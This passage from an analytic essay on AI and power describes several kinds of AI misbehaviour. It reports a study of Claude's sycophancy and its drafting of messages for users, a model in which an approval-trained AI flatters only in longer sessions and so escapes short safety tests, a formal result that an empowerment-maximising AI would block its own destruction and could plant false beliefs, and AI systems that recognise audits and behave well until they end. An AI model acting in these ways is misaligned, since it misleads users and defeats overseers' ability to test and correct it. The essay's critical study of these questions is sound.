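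When the researchers compared Opus's ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Small errors also matter a great deal when counting rare events. Suppose 40 out of 100,000 conversations are severe, and the classifier finds them all but also wrongly flags one in 2,500 of the others. It will report about 80 severe conversations, twice the true number. Sharma and colleagues warn that their figures are imprecise. Their search for people who treated Claude as a master, for instance, also turned up people who made Claude call them "Master".

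Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two helped write Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment. The results do not make Anthropic look good, so there is no particular reason to suspect it of hiding anything. But if Claude does not recognize the kind of flattery it produces, it may also miss that flattery when judging conversations. The researchers published their instructions to the classifier so that others can try them on other chatbots, but outsiders cannot recheck the original conversations.

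### How often, and about what

The potential for reality distortion was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000. If each conversation came from a different person, about one user in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, but the researchers expect the rate to differ between chatbots.

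The combined rate of moderate and severe cases varied widely by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all Claude use and is partly why the overall average is low.

When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing too eagerly with what users already believed, and seldom by inventing things. For example, it wrote "CONFIRMED" to people who thought intelligence agencies were following them. It also called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word. Most of these users had asked for a verdict or a script, and few objected to what they got.

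The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against her values in 0.018%. Some users sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates may be too low, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude, and people with a false belief usually don't know it is false. But a user who regrets a message did not necessarily act against her values. Someone whose declaration of love goes badly may wish she had not sent it, even if she meant it.

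### Users' ratings and the rise in 2025

Users can rate Claude with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values.

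A company that trained its chatbot only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. To see whether Anthropic's training did so, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to get Claude to take over. Choosing the answers it scored highest made little difference to how many were disempowering, so the preference model neither caused nor corrected the problem, at least on these examples.

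The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise was spread over several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

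The mix of people who give ratings may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 500 complaints about bad code and 20 disempowering conversations. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the disempowering share rises from 2% to 2.9%. The researchers do not know which explanation is right.

### Empowerment in bits

In computer science, "empowerment" has a technical meaning that Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next:

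E = max I(A; S)

A is the action and S is the state of the world that follows. I is their mutual information, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If four actions lead reliably to four different outcomes, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an assistant's behaviour leaves only two outcomes, she has 1 bit, even if she can still perform all four actions. If the same thing happens whatever she does, she has 0 bits.

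We can calculate this measure without knowing what a person wants, which is convenient but also a weakness. A prisoner who can choose between four meals has 2 bits, while a free woman who can choose between two careers has only 1.

### POWER and the choice of goals

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER, which does take goals into account. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is the average of the best result someone could achieve for each of many possible goals:

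POWER(s) = average over goals R of V\*(s, R)

V\* is the best result attainable from situation s if the goal is R. Turner and his co-authors used the idea to prove that, for most goals in their models, the best strategy favours situations with more options. AI safety researchers cite such theorems as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power.

A person's POWER depends on which goals one assumes she might have. Suppose a customer might want tea, coffee or water. One café serves tea and coffee, and another serves only water. If the three goals are equally likely, her POWER is 2/3 in the first café and 1/3 in the second. If there is an 80% chance that she wants water, it is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, cites critics who argue that the theorems about power-seeking depend on this kind of assumption. The example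 also shows that someone can have high POWER without any control. The customer in the second café can't choose what she gets, and she scores 0.8 only because she will probably like it.

### A measure based on attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start with the chance C that a person would attain each possible goal, reduced if she has to wait. Her power in bits is then

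I = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Squaring gives more weight to goals that she can attain reliably. If she can attain any of four goals with certainty, she has 2 bits, as with empowerment. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and she has 0 bits. The calculation also allows for human error, so giving her too many options can reduce her power.

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase this kind of power, especially for people who have little. They calculate that such a system would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. In most versions of one simple model, it would let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. They also expect, without formal proof, that the system might gain more power for itself than for the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only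 it understands. It might also give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour if that helped them cooperate.

Those false beliefs would count as increasing people's power on Heitzig and Potham's measure but as disempowering them on Sharma's. An AI system that nobody can destroy might also help people attain more of their goals while they lost the ability to correct it. A developer who says a product empowers its users should therefore say which measure she means.

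### Control lost through advice

Oberman's paper, published in August 2026, is about an AI system that can only give advice. Oberman sets four tests for a measure of power in this setting:

1. It should not depend on assumptions about which goals a person might have.
2. It should measure the ability to change outcomes, not the luck of having good ones.
3. The adviser's power should be zero if its advice has no effect, and as great as if it acted directly if the person always obeys.
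4. Subtraction should give the size of a person's loss.

According to Oberman, POWER fails the tests about assumed goals and luck, and empowerment fails the test about loss. Empowerment is measured in bits, and a drop in bits shows that someone has fewer distinct outcomes to choose from, but not how much less she can get of what she wants.

Oberman measures what a person can guarantee herself whatever an adviser says, and compares this to Pettit's idea of freedom. In the simplest example, she chooses between a hard, worthwhile task and an easy, worthless one. If she follows advice 30% of the time, the worst possible adviser could make her waste 30% of her time, so her guarantee falls from 1 to 0.7. The guarantee falls even if the adviser has never misled her, though a separate index accounts for good advice.

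Her reliance ε, the share of the time that she follows advice, can change:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose reliance doesn't fade, and a developer rewards the AI system for users' approval. A flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 now because it is less useful, but raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. That adds 0.01 of approval in every later round, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. Flattery in the first round adds a total of 0.097 over the rest of a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 over the rest of a 16-round session. The system's best strategy therefore includes flattery only in the longer session, and a safety test that stopped after 15 rounds would miss it.

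A fixed limit on the advice's influence would protect part of the person's guarantee. Erasing the system's memory often enough could remove the incentive to flatter. Neither would undo harm already done, and both would make the system less useful.

Oberman used no data from users. The high ratings in the Claude study make it more plausible that reliant users approve more, but Sharma and colleagues did not test whether reliance caused the ratings. Oberman's model also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a different route.

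### When help for one person hurts another

All these calculations can miss people who never use the system. If a manager's AI assistant keeps booking the best meeting rooms, her colleagues lose some control over their own work. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 randomly generated layouts of a small grid. A simulated user and bystander walked towards their goals while an assistant moved boxes that could block their way.

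The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. They used a version of empowerment based on what people actually do. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
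|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The percentages near 50% are hard to interpret because the paper's definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant with no consistent effect might still produce a loss in about half the layouts. The bottom row is much better evidence. The layouts and the assistant's abilities were the same in both columns, so the gap between 27% and 96% must come from what the assistant was trained to do. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because his movements got in the user's way. The other assistant had been trained on forecasts that allowed for a bystander moving at random, so it had less reason to stop him.

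Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so someone has to decide how to weigh the bystander's control against the user's goals. The simulated bystander also never learned to respond, whereas a real colleague might complain or start booking rooms earlier.

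Conversations with Claude can also affect people who take no part in them. If a man's girlfriend leaves him because Claude called him "toxic", the Claude study does not measure his loss.

### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of how much influence people have across a whole society. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much popular content AI produces and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. Their political indicators include the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces.

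Governments publish some relevant figures, including the labour share and consumer spending, which is about 70% of American GDP. The Claude study rated users' attachment to AI, but only for one company's chatbot. Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads covers only one kind of work at one company.

For some of the other indicators, researchers would first have to agree on what to count. If a manager approves 98 of 100 recommendations from an AI system, one statistician might record 98 human decisions and another 98 AI decisions. Consumer spending has a different weakness, because it would look the same whether people lived on their wages or on payments that a government could stop at will.

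### Why individual power does not add up

Adding up individuals' power can understate the power they have as a group. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposal and 600 are in favour. No single voter could have changed the result, so each has 0 bits of control over it, given how the others voted. The sum is also 0, although the voters together decided the result.

Adding up each person's power can also count the same power twice. If two colleagues share a meeting room, each can decide whether to use it when the other stays away, so each has 1 bit of power. Adding these gives 2 bits, but together they have only about 1.6 bits, because they can produce only three outcomes: the first colleague has the room, the second has it, or nobody does.

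A total also doesn't show how power is distributed. Ten people with 2 bits each have 20 bits between them, and so do nine people with 1 bit each and one person with 11. In the second group, the person with 11 bits can choose among 2,048 outcomes, while each of the others can choose between two. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index can measure market concentration because market shares always add up to 100%, but power has no fixed total to divide.

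Heitzig and Potham deal with inequality by giving more weight to people with less power. At one setting of their formula, if one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain for three others who had 1 bit each can make up for the loss. This weighting is a moral choice, like the welfare weights that Kasy and Abebe try to infer from an algorithm's decisions. Heitzig and Potham also say they have not studied how people affect each other's power, which is the main subject of most theories of power.

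The rates in the Claude study have the same limitation. Thousands of people could adopt unrelated delusions without changing who governs them. But if a chatbot nudged millions of voters towards one candidate, as the owner of a feed could, a classifier might rate every conversation as mild and miss the combined effect.

### The six questions for the Claude study

1. Who gains control? Perhaps nobody. Claude influences some users' beliefs and decisions, and Anthropic shapes Claude, but the study does not show that either steered users towards its own ends.
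2. Over whom? Users, especially vulnerable ones and those who ask about their relationships or health. Their partners and relatives may also suffer.
3. By what means? Claude agrees too readily, passes moral judgement and writes messages for people to send. Users often ask it to.
4. How much, compared with no AI? The study does not say. Some of these users might otherwise have asked a friend, a fortune-teller or an internet forum, and had advice that was better or worse.
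5. Can those affected refuse or contest it? They can ignore Claude or argue with it, but few of those in the worrying conversations did. It is hard to contest a false belief that one has already accepted.
6. Can it be reversed? Anthropic can retrain Claude, and a user can change her mind. She may not be able to repair a relationship that she ended on its advice.

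## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases give very different answers to the six questions.

| Case | Who gains control? | Over whom? | By what means? | How much, compared with no AI? | Can they refuse or contest it? | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whoever chooses what the score predicts | Defendants | A score that influences a judge | Unknown | It is hard, but a judge can override the score | Yes, except for days already spent in jail |
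| Face recognition in China | Police and the state | Possible protesters | Identification and fear | More software cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by a quarter | Hardly | Yes, but police and suppliers want to keep it |
| Uber in Britain | Uber | Drivers | Hidden fares, separate offers, unpaid waiting | Unknown | They can refuse a trip but not negotiate | Yes, if Uber chooses or a law compels it |
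| Compute | Hyperscalers and chip companies | AI developers and their customers | Refusing supply, setting terms, buying stakes | Unknown | Rich developers can | Contracts expire, but a chip factory takes years to build |
| Data work in Kenya | OpenAI and Meta | Labellers and moderators | Contractors and the threat to leave | Unknown | They can resign or sue | By law, though psychological harm may last |
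| Screenwriters and AI staff | Writers and, to a lesser extent, AI staff | Studios and AI companies | A strike, a contract, publicity | Writers mostly kept what they had | Writers can refuse ChatGPT but cannot veto training | The contract expires in 2030 |
| Gradual disempowerment | Owners of AI, AI systems or nobody | Most people | Nobody needs their work | Unknown | They can vote and strike while that still counts | Less easily as people lose skills |
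| AI-enabled coup | A few people, or the AI | Everyone in the country | AI replaces people who could refuse | Unknown | Strikes and disobedience might fail | Possibly not |
| Claude conversations | Perhaps nobody | Users, especially vulnerable ones | Flattery, verdicts and ready-made messages | Unknown | They can, but few in the worrying conversations did | Mostly |

The row on coups leaves out the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

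The column comparing each case with no AI is the weakest. Only the Chinese study offers an estimate, and it compares more software with less rather than none, so nobody has fully measured a power shift.

### Three recurring mechanisms

AI can replace people whose cooperation somebody used to need. A usurper with loyal machines needs fewer soldiers, and a studio with a good enough script generator needs fewer writers. Gradual disempowerment works the same way on a larger scale. China shows a small sign of this, as police departments there hired fewer people after buying the software. The other five cases lack this mechanism. Courts still need judges, Uber still needs drivers, and Facebook's work in Kenya went to other moderators. Chip owners gain power because developers need them more. A woman who confides in Claude may need her friends less, but nobody gains power over them as a result.

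AI can also give one side information that the other lacks. Uber knows the fare, the Chinese police know who was at the demonstration, and an AI company knows better than its staff how soon it could operate without them. But power does not always depend on such an advantage, so *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) is too narrow in proposing that researchers treat power in AI systems as informational asymmetry. A developer may understand every clause of its cloud contract and still have nowhere else to buy chips. Gradual disempowerment could happen in public view, and Claude misleads people mostly by repeating what they already believe.

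Finally, AI can make it harder to leave or to appeal. People can't easily avoid street cameras, and a coup might leave them no court to appeal to. But two cases clearly lack this mechanism, because the writers won new rights to refuse and Claude's users can close the window. In some other cases, AI is not the main obstacle. Kenyan moderators struggle to hold Meta to account because it hired them through a contractor, a practice companies followed long before they used AI.

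### Units, rankings and structure

If power is the same quantity in all these cases, there should be a way to compare how much of it each one involves. The units don't allow this, because researchers have measured days in jail, take rates, market shares and bits. Researchers could ask people how much money they would accept to spend a day in jail, much as Stevenson and Mayson asked people to weigh jail against crime, but the answers would measure harm rather than power.

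Some power shifts can be ranked without a common unit. One shift is clearly larger than another if it affects more people, affects them more deeply, or is harder to contest and reverse, and is no smaller in the other respects. A successful coup outranks Uber's pay algorithm on this test. COMPAS and Uber are harder to compare, because jail is worse than low pay but Uber affects people who have done nothing to bring them before a court. If a researcher gives COMPAS 5 points for depth and 2 for reach, and gives Uber 2 for depth and 5 for reach, the two tie when depth and reach count equally. Otherwise, the ranking depends on which counts more.

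Such a ranking also compares a hypothetical coup with the pay drivers already receive. Deciding which deserves more attention would require knowing how likely the coup is.

The cases might still share a structure. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how readily language models help users who want to shift power, cites Stead and Hobbs's division of extreme power concentration into acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. A lasting coup would involve all three. Uber has acquired control at its drivers' expense, but it could restore the old commission at any time. The hyperscalers have acquired chips, though nobody has measured how much choice others lost. Some of Claude's users may have lost control without anybody acquiring it.

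Some lessons from one case apply to another even when the cases share only part of their structure. An economist knows that a single seller can overcharge for bread or steel without having a common unit for the two. Similarly, refusing to work is a threat only while somebody needs the work, for screenwriters and soldiers alike. But a shared structure does not mean that an unfair risk score is a small catastrophe, or that the two harms should be added together.

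### From present power shifts to catastrophe

The causal reading needs a path from today's power shifts to a later disaster, but it doesn't need a common unit. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of path. In a decisive risk, an abrupt event causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the standard example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips gathers resources until nobody can stop it. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

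The paths also differ in how harm spreads. A superintelligent system could reach every part of society. Ordinary AI systems each affect only some parts, but on the accumulative path their effects combine and weaken society's ability to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an invented scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they expect surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

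Only some of these factors are power shifts. Mass surveillance is one, but hackers with little power could carry out the attack that starts the collapse. Current power shifts might make society more fragile without being the main cause of its collapse.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread everywhere, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, because societies kept functioning and international connections also helped them share vaccines.

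Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a useful way to separate these claims. They count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The probability of at least one of them is

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is an existential outcome, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused at least partly by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome if C happens. Power shifts could affect any part of the formula. Rivalry between states might raise P(C), weaker institutions might lower Q, and gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term because it can happen without a sudden disaster.

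If P(C) is 10% and Q is 95%, the first term is 0.5%. If surveillance and distrust reduce Q to 90%, the term doubles to 1%, even though the catastrophe itself is no more likely. These numbers are only an illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates.

The available evidence concerns the early steps in such paths. Kasirzadeh suggests that governments could increase surveillance, citizens could resist it, and governments could respond with more surveillance. In China, unrest did lead police to buy more face-recognition software, but the software then seems to have reduced unrest. That loop would tend to settle down instead of escalating, unlike the one Kasirzadeh describes, though it might be just as bad for political freedom.

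The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how much AI has reduced junior hiring, and none has shown that the young people affected lost political influence. Cloud companies have acquired rights over AI developers, but no study connects those rights to a seizure of power. For the last step, from a weakened society to permanent collapse, Kasirzadeh leaves the danger thresholds and simulations to future work.

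Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each link needs its own argument, and that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Five companies could own most of the world's AI chips for decades and do no harm beyond overcharging for them. Anyone who predicts worse has to explain how the companies' influence would become dangerous and why courts, elections or rivals would fail to correct it. A rich enough company could plausibly weaken the bodies meant to restrain it, but that is a further claim about lobbying and regulation, and market shares are not enough to prove it.

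### How 272 experts rated power centralisation

With so little evidence about the later links, people often turn to expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

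For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or locked-in authoritarian rule. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe if no new measures are taken | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
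|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Power centralisation came fourth, but only 0.02 points behind first place, which is a meaningless gap. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

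The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the average, so individual experts could be much further apart than the intervals suggest. Their typical severity ratings were similar, but they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as power centralisation. Only the 80 people who claimed expertise in that risk were eligible to rate its severity, and specialists may overrate the danger they study. Saeri and colleagues also chose people for their knowledge of AI risk, not for a record of accurate forecasts.

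A more basic problem is that the category, whose full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", covers inequality as well as control. In written comments, one expert worried that large companies would force promising start-ups to close. Another worried about the gap between rich and poor countries, and a third thought AI companies might buy so many physical assets that other people could no longer afford them. A financial crash could also pass the $100 billion threshold without weakening anyone's vote. The 18% therefore combines judgements about several dangers, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance of a coup.

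For nearly all the risks, the experts gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for prevention. These groups have a conflict of interest over power centralisation, because they are the most likely to gain from it. A developer does not want its model to spread false information by accident, but it may well want a larger share of the market.

### Objections to a power-centred account

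The experts' comments support the objection that "power" can be stretched as easily as "fair". A company can pick a flattering measure of either. Uber can cite an average take rate that has not risen, and a chatbot developer can say that its product empowers users because they get more done. Requiring people to say who gained power over whom does exclude some things, such as the loss of a job by itself. But people can still manipulate the choice of measure, so researchers should choose it before they see the results.

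A takeover by misaligned AI might benefit no person. A machine that turns the world into paperclips does not serve its owner, so asking whose interests it serves does not help. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) avoids this problem by counting AI as a holder of power, alongside the state, enterprises and people. We can then still describe a takeover in terms of power, but the usual remedies would not work, because people cannot sue such a machine or vote it out, and a strike is useless against something that does not need their work. They would have to prevent it, partly through alignment research. Questions about power would still matter before a takeover, since somebody decides who may build the system and who can stop it.

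Other harms need no prior power shift. If hospital software misses a tumour that a radiologist would have seen, the patient may die without anyone having gained power over her. Power might explain why the hospital ignored earlier complaints, but better testing could have saved her no matter who ran the hospital. An engineered pathogen raises a similar difficulty. AI could be said to give the attacker power to kill, but only in the sense that a kitchen knife gives power to anyone who buys one. Counting that as a power shift would make the claim that all AI harms are power shifts true by definition, and so uninformative.

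Some power shifts are legitimate. Suppose a tax office uses AI to find rich people who hide their income. The state gains power over them, and most voters would probably approve. Kalluri's standard, that power should move from the most powerful to the least, seems to count against the program because the state is more powerful than any taxpayer. Kalluri could reply that the money helps poorer citizens, but that depends on how the government spends it. Lazar's standards handle the case better because they cover what the power is for, who has the right to use it and whether a taxpayer can appeal. On this view, evidence of a power shift is a reason to look more closely, but a moral argument is still needed to judge whether the shift is wrong.

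Dispersing power can be dangerous too, as the debate over open weights illustrates. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain model to start an epidemic. If 1,000 people have access to it, the chance that any of them would do so is about 0.1%. If 10 million people have access, about ten of them probably would. But the 1,000 might use their exclusive access to dominate everyone else. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither concentration nor wide access is automatically safe.

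*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that making all information public also creates opportunities to concentrate power. It predicts that the few with the most computing power will gain nearly exclusive control of AI models.

The dilemma is less severe if we separate the ability to use a dangerous system from the authority to decide how people use it. Requiring two officers to use separate keys to launch a missile prevents either from launching it alone, without giving anyone else a missile. Forethought's proposal that several officials approve any large military operation works the same way. A government could also require a developer to keep a dangerous model on guarded computers, and let a court or an independent panel decide who may use it and for what. Users would have less independence than with a model they could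 download, and this would protect the public only while the court or panel could refuse both the government and the developer.

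## Studies that a programme centred on power would run

Most of the nine cases lack a comparison without AI. Researchers could get one by studying organisations that introduce a system in some places before others. They should also say in advance which result would count against their hypothesis.

### Four designs

| | Discrimination | Surveillance | Work | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A risk score makes it harder for minority claimants to get errors corrected | Face recognition keeps people away from protests | A pricing app weakens couriers' bargaining power | AI lets fewer people make a dangerous change to a model |
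| Actors | A benefits agency and its claimants | City police and possible protesters | A delivery company and its couriers | An AI developer's executives and staff |
| Decision at stake | Refusing a benefit | Going to a lawful demonstration | Accepting a job at the price offered | Approving or blocking the change |
| Comparison without AI | Offices that don't have the score yet | Districts with cameras but no face recognition | Depots where a person still sets the pay | The same exercise with people doing the AI's work |
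| Indicator | Share of wrong refusals that appeals correct, by ethnic group | Attendance, and how many people stay away out of fear | How much the offer rises after a refusal | How often someone stops the change |
| Data source | Appeal records and reviewed files | Head counts and anonymous surveys | Couriers' records of their offers | Observers' notes and the developer's logs |
| Result against the hypothesis | The share falls no further for minority claimants than for others | Attendance and fear are the same in both kinds of district | Refusals raise pay as much under the app | People stop the change just as often when AI does the work |

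A finding of "no difference" counts against a hypothesis only if the study was large enough to detect a difference, so researchers should state beforehand the smallest difference that would matter. Formal measures such as empowerment would be hard to use in these studies because nobody can list every option a courier or claimant has.

In the surveillance study, people may fear the software before the police switch it on, so researchers should record the date of the announcement separately from the date of first use. If attendance at protests falls after the announcement while the software is still off, fear alone is enough to keep people away. The researchers should count protesters from photographs too coarse to show faces, so that they don't create the list of protesters that people fear.

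In the work study, pay might rise after couriers refuse jobs even if the refusals have no effect, because couriers mostly refuse bad jobs and the company might raise the pay for those anyway. To isolate the effect of refusing, researchers could pay volunteers to turn down offers chosen at random. They could recruit one courier in ten at some depots and half the couriers at others, since the company may be able to ignore a few refusals but not many. They should also check whether the volunteers get less work afterwards. Data access requests, like those Uber's drivers made, could fill gaps in the couriers' own records.

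### An invented example: appeals at a benefits agency

The figures in this example are invented. A benefits agency buys a risk score to help officials decide which claims to refuse. It gives the score to a randomly chosen half of its offices a year before the rest. The table shows the share of appeals that claimants win.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the score | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
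| Offices without it | 20% | 18% | −2 points |

The offices without the score show what would probably have happened anyway, for instance because appeal panels became stricter. The estimated effect of the score is the difference between the two changes:

(12 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −6 points

Two explanations fit a fall of six points equally well. A campaigner could say that claimants have become weaker because they don't know how to challenge a number. The agency could reply that its first decisions have improved, so the panels have fewer mistakes to correct.

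An independent review would tell them apart. Reviewers would take a random sample of refusals from before and after the change, including refusals that nobody appealed, and decide each case again without seeing the score or the name of the office. Suppose each half of the agency refuses 10,000 claims a year, 2,000 of those claimants appeal, and only wrongly refused claimants win. Before the score was introduced, 400 people won in each half. If the reviewers estimate that 1,000 refusals in each half were wrong, appeals corrected 40% of the errors.

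After the change, 240 people win in the offices with the score. What this means depends on how many wrong refusals the reviewers find there:

| Wrong refusals | Share that appeals correct | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 240 ÷ 600 = 40% | Better first decisions |
| 1,000 | 240 ÷ 1,000 = 24% | Weaker claimants |
| 800 | 240 ÷ 800 = 30% | Some of each |

In the offices without the score, 360 people win their appeals. If the reviewers find 900 wrong refusals there, appeals still correct 40% of them, so nothing else has weakened claimants in the meantime.

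The sample has to be fairly large. With 400 files from the offices with the score, reviewers would expect to find 24 errors if decisions had improved and 40 if they hadn't, but either number could easily differ by about ten by chance. With 1,600 files, they would expect 96 or 160, a gap too large to be easily explained by chance.

The share of errors corrected is also a better indicator than the share of appeals won. Suppose the score discourages people so much that only 500 appeal, mostly those with the strongest cases, and 200 of them win. The success rate doubles to 40%, but if there are still 1,000 wrong refusals, four fifths of them now go uncorrected.

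To study discrimination, the researchers would repeat the calculation for each ethnic group. The agency might wrongly refuse the same share of claims in two groups, while appeals corrected 40% of the errors in one group and 20% in the other. An audit of error rates would miss this difference in corrections. The review also cannot show that the income limit is too low, because the reviewers apply the agency's rules.

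This design has the comparison that Kasy and Abebe's audit lacked, since some offices have no score at all. If an agency refuses to draw lots, researchers might still be able to use chance in who handles each case. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York to estimate each racial group's average risk of misconduct before trial, even though nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. A similar study of benefits could compare claims that happened to reach officials who follow the score closely with claims that reached officials who often ignore it.

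### Studying a takeover before it happens

Nobody can run a trial of a takeover, but researchers can study some of the conditions that would make one easier.

An AI developer could record who may give a model instructions, retrain it or switch off its monitoring, and whose approval they need. A researcher could use this record to work out the smallest group able to change the model without anyone else's consent. If a change needs one of three executives and two of five safety staff, the smallest group is three people. If an executive can replace the safety staff at will, that executive may be able to make the change alone. If the smallest group stayed the same size or grew as AI took over more of the company's work, the fear that AI concentrates control would lose some support.

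Such records can become paperwork that protects nobody. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, calls model-focused audits and documentation "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" when people adopt them without considering how they would lead to safety. The developer could test its records by having someone make a harmless unauthorised change and seeing whether anyone notices.

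Researchers can test audits for hidden loyalties in a similar way. One team trains some copies of a model to favour a fictional person, and another team tries to pick them out of a larger set. The set must include unaltered copies, because otherwise auditors could get a perfect score by calling every model disloyal. Even if there are 20 planted loyalties and the auditors find them all with no false alarms, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. A real plotter might also hide a loyalty in a way the researchers had not thought of.

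Institutional exercises test people instead of models. Staff at an agency or an AI company could receive an order of doubtful legality, and observers would record how often someone stops it. In half of the exercises, people would carry out every step. In the other half, an AI system would do most of the work and fewer people would see the order. Participants may be more willing to disobey than usual because they know they will not go to prison for it. This applies to both halves, so the difference between them is more informative than either rate alone.

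Researchers can use past coups to test the claim that a country is safer when plotters need many accomplices. They would collect failed attempts as well as successful ones, and estimate how many military units each plot needed without considering whether it succeeded. If plots that needed wide cooperation succeeded as often as the others, Forethought's argument would be weaker. The historical record is incomplete, though, because plotters who expected soldiers to refuse may never have tried.

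None of this evidence can give the probability of a takeover. A capable AI system might recognise an audit or an exercise and behave well until it was over, and future systems may have abilities that no current test covers. These studies can show that a safeguard fails, but one that passes them all could still fail against a stronger system or a cleverer plotter.

### Studying judges instead of defendants

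Some researchers want to change whom they study as well as what they measure. The anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", that is, to study elites as well as people with little power. *Studying up* (Barabas and colleagues, 2020) makes the same case to researchers on algorithmic fairness. It uses the example of pretrial risk assessment, shifting the focus from defendants to the people with authority in the courts.

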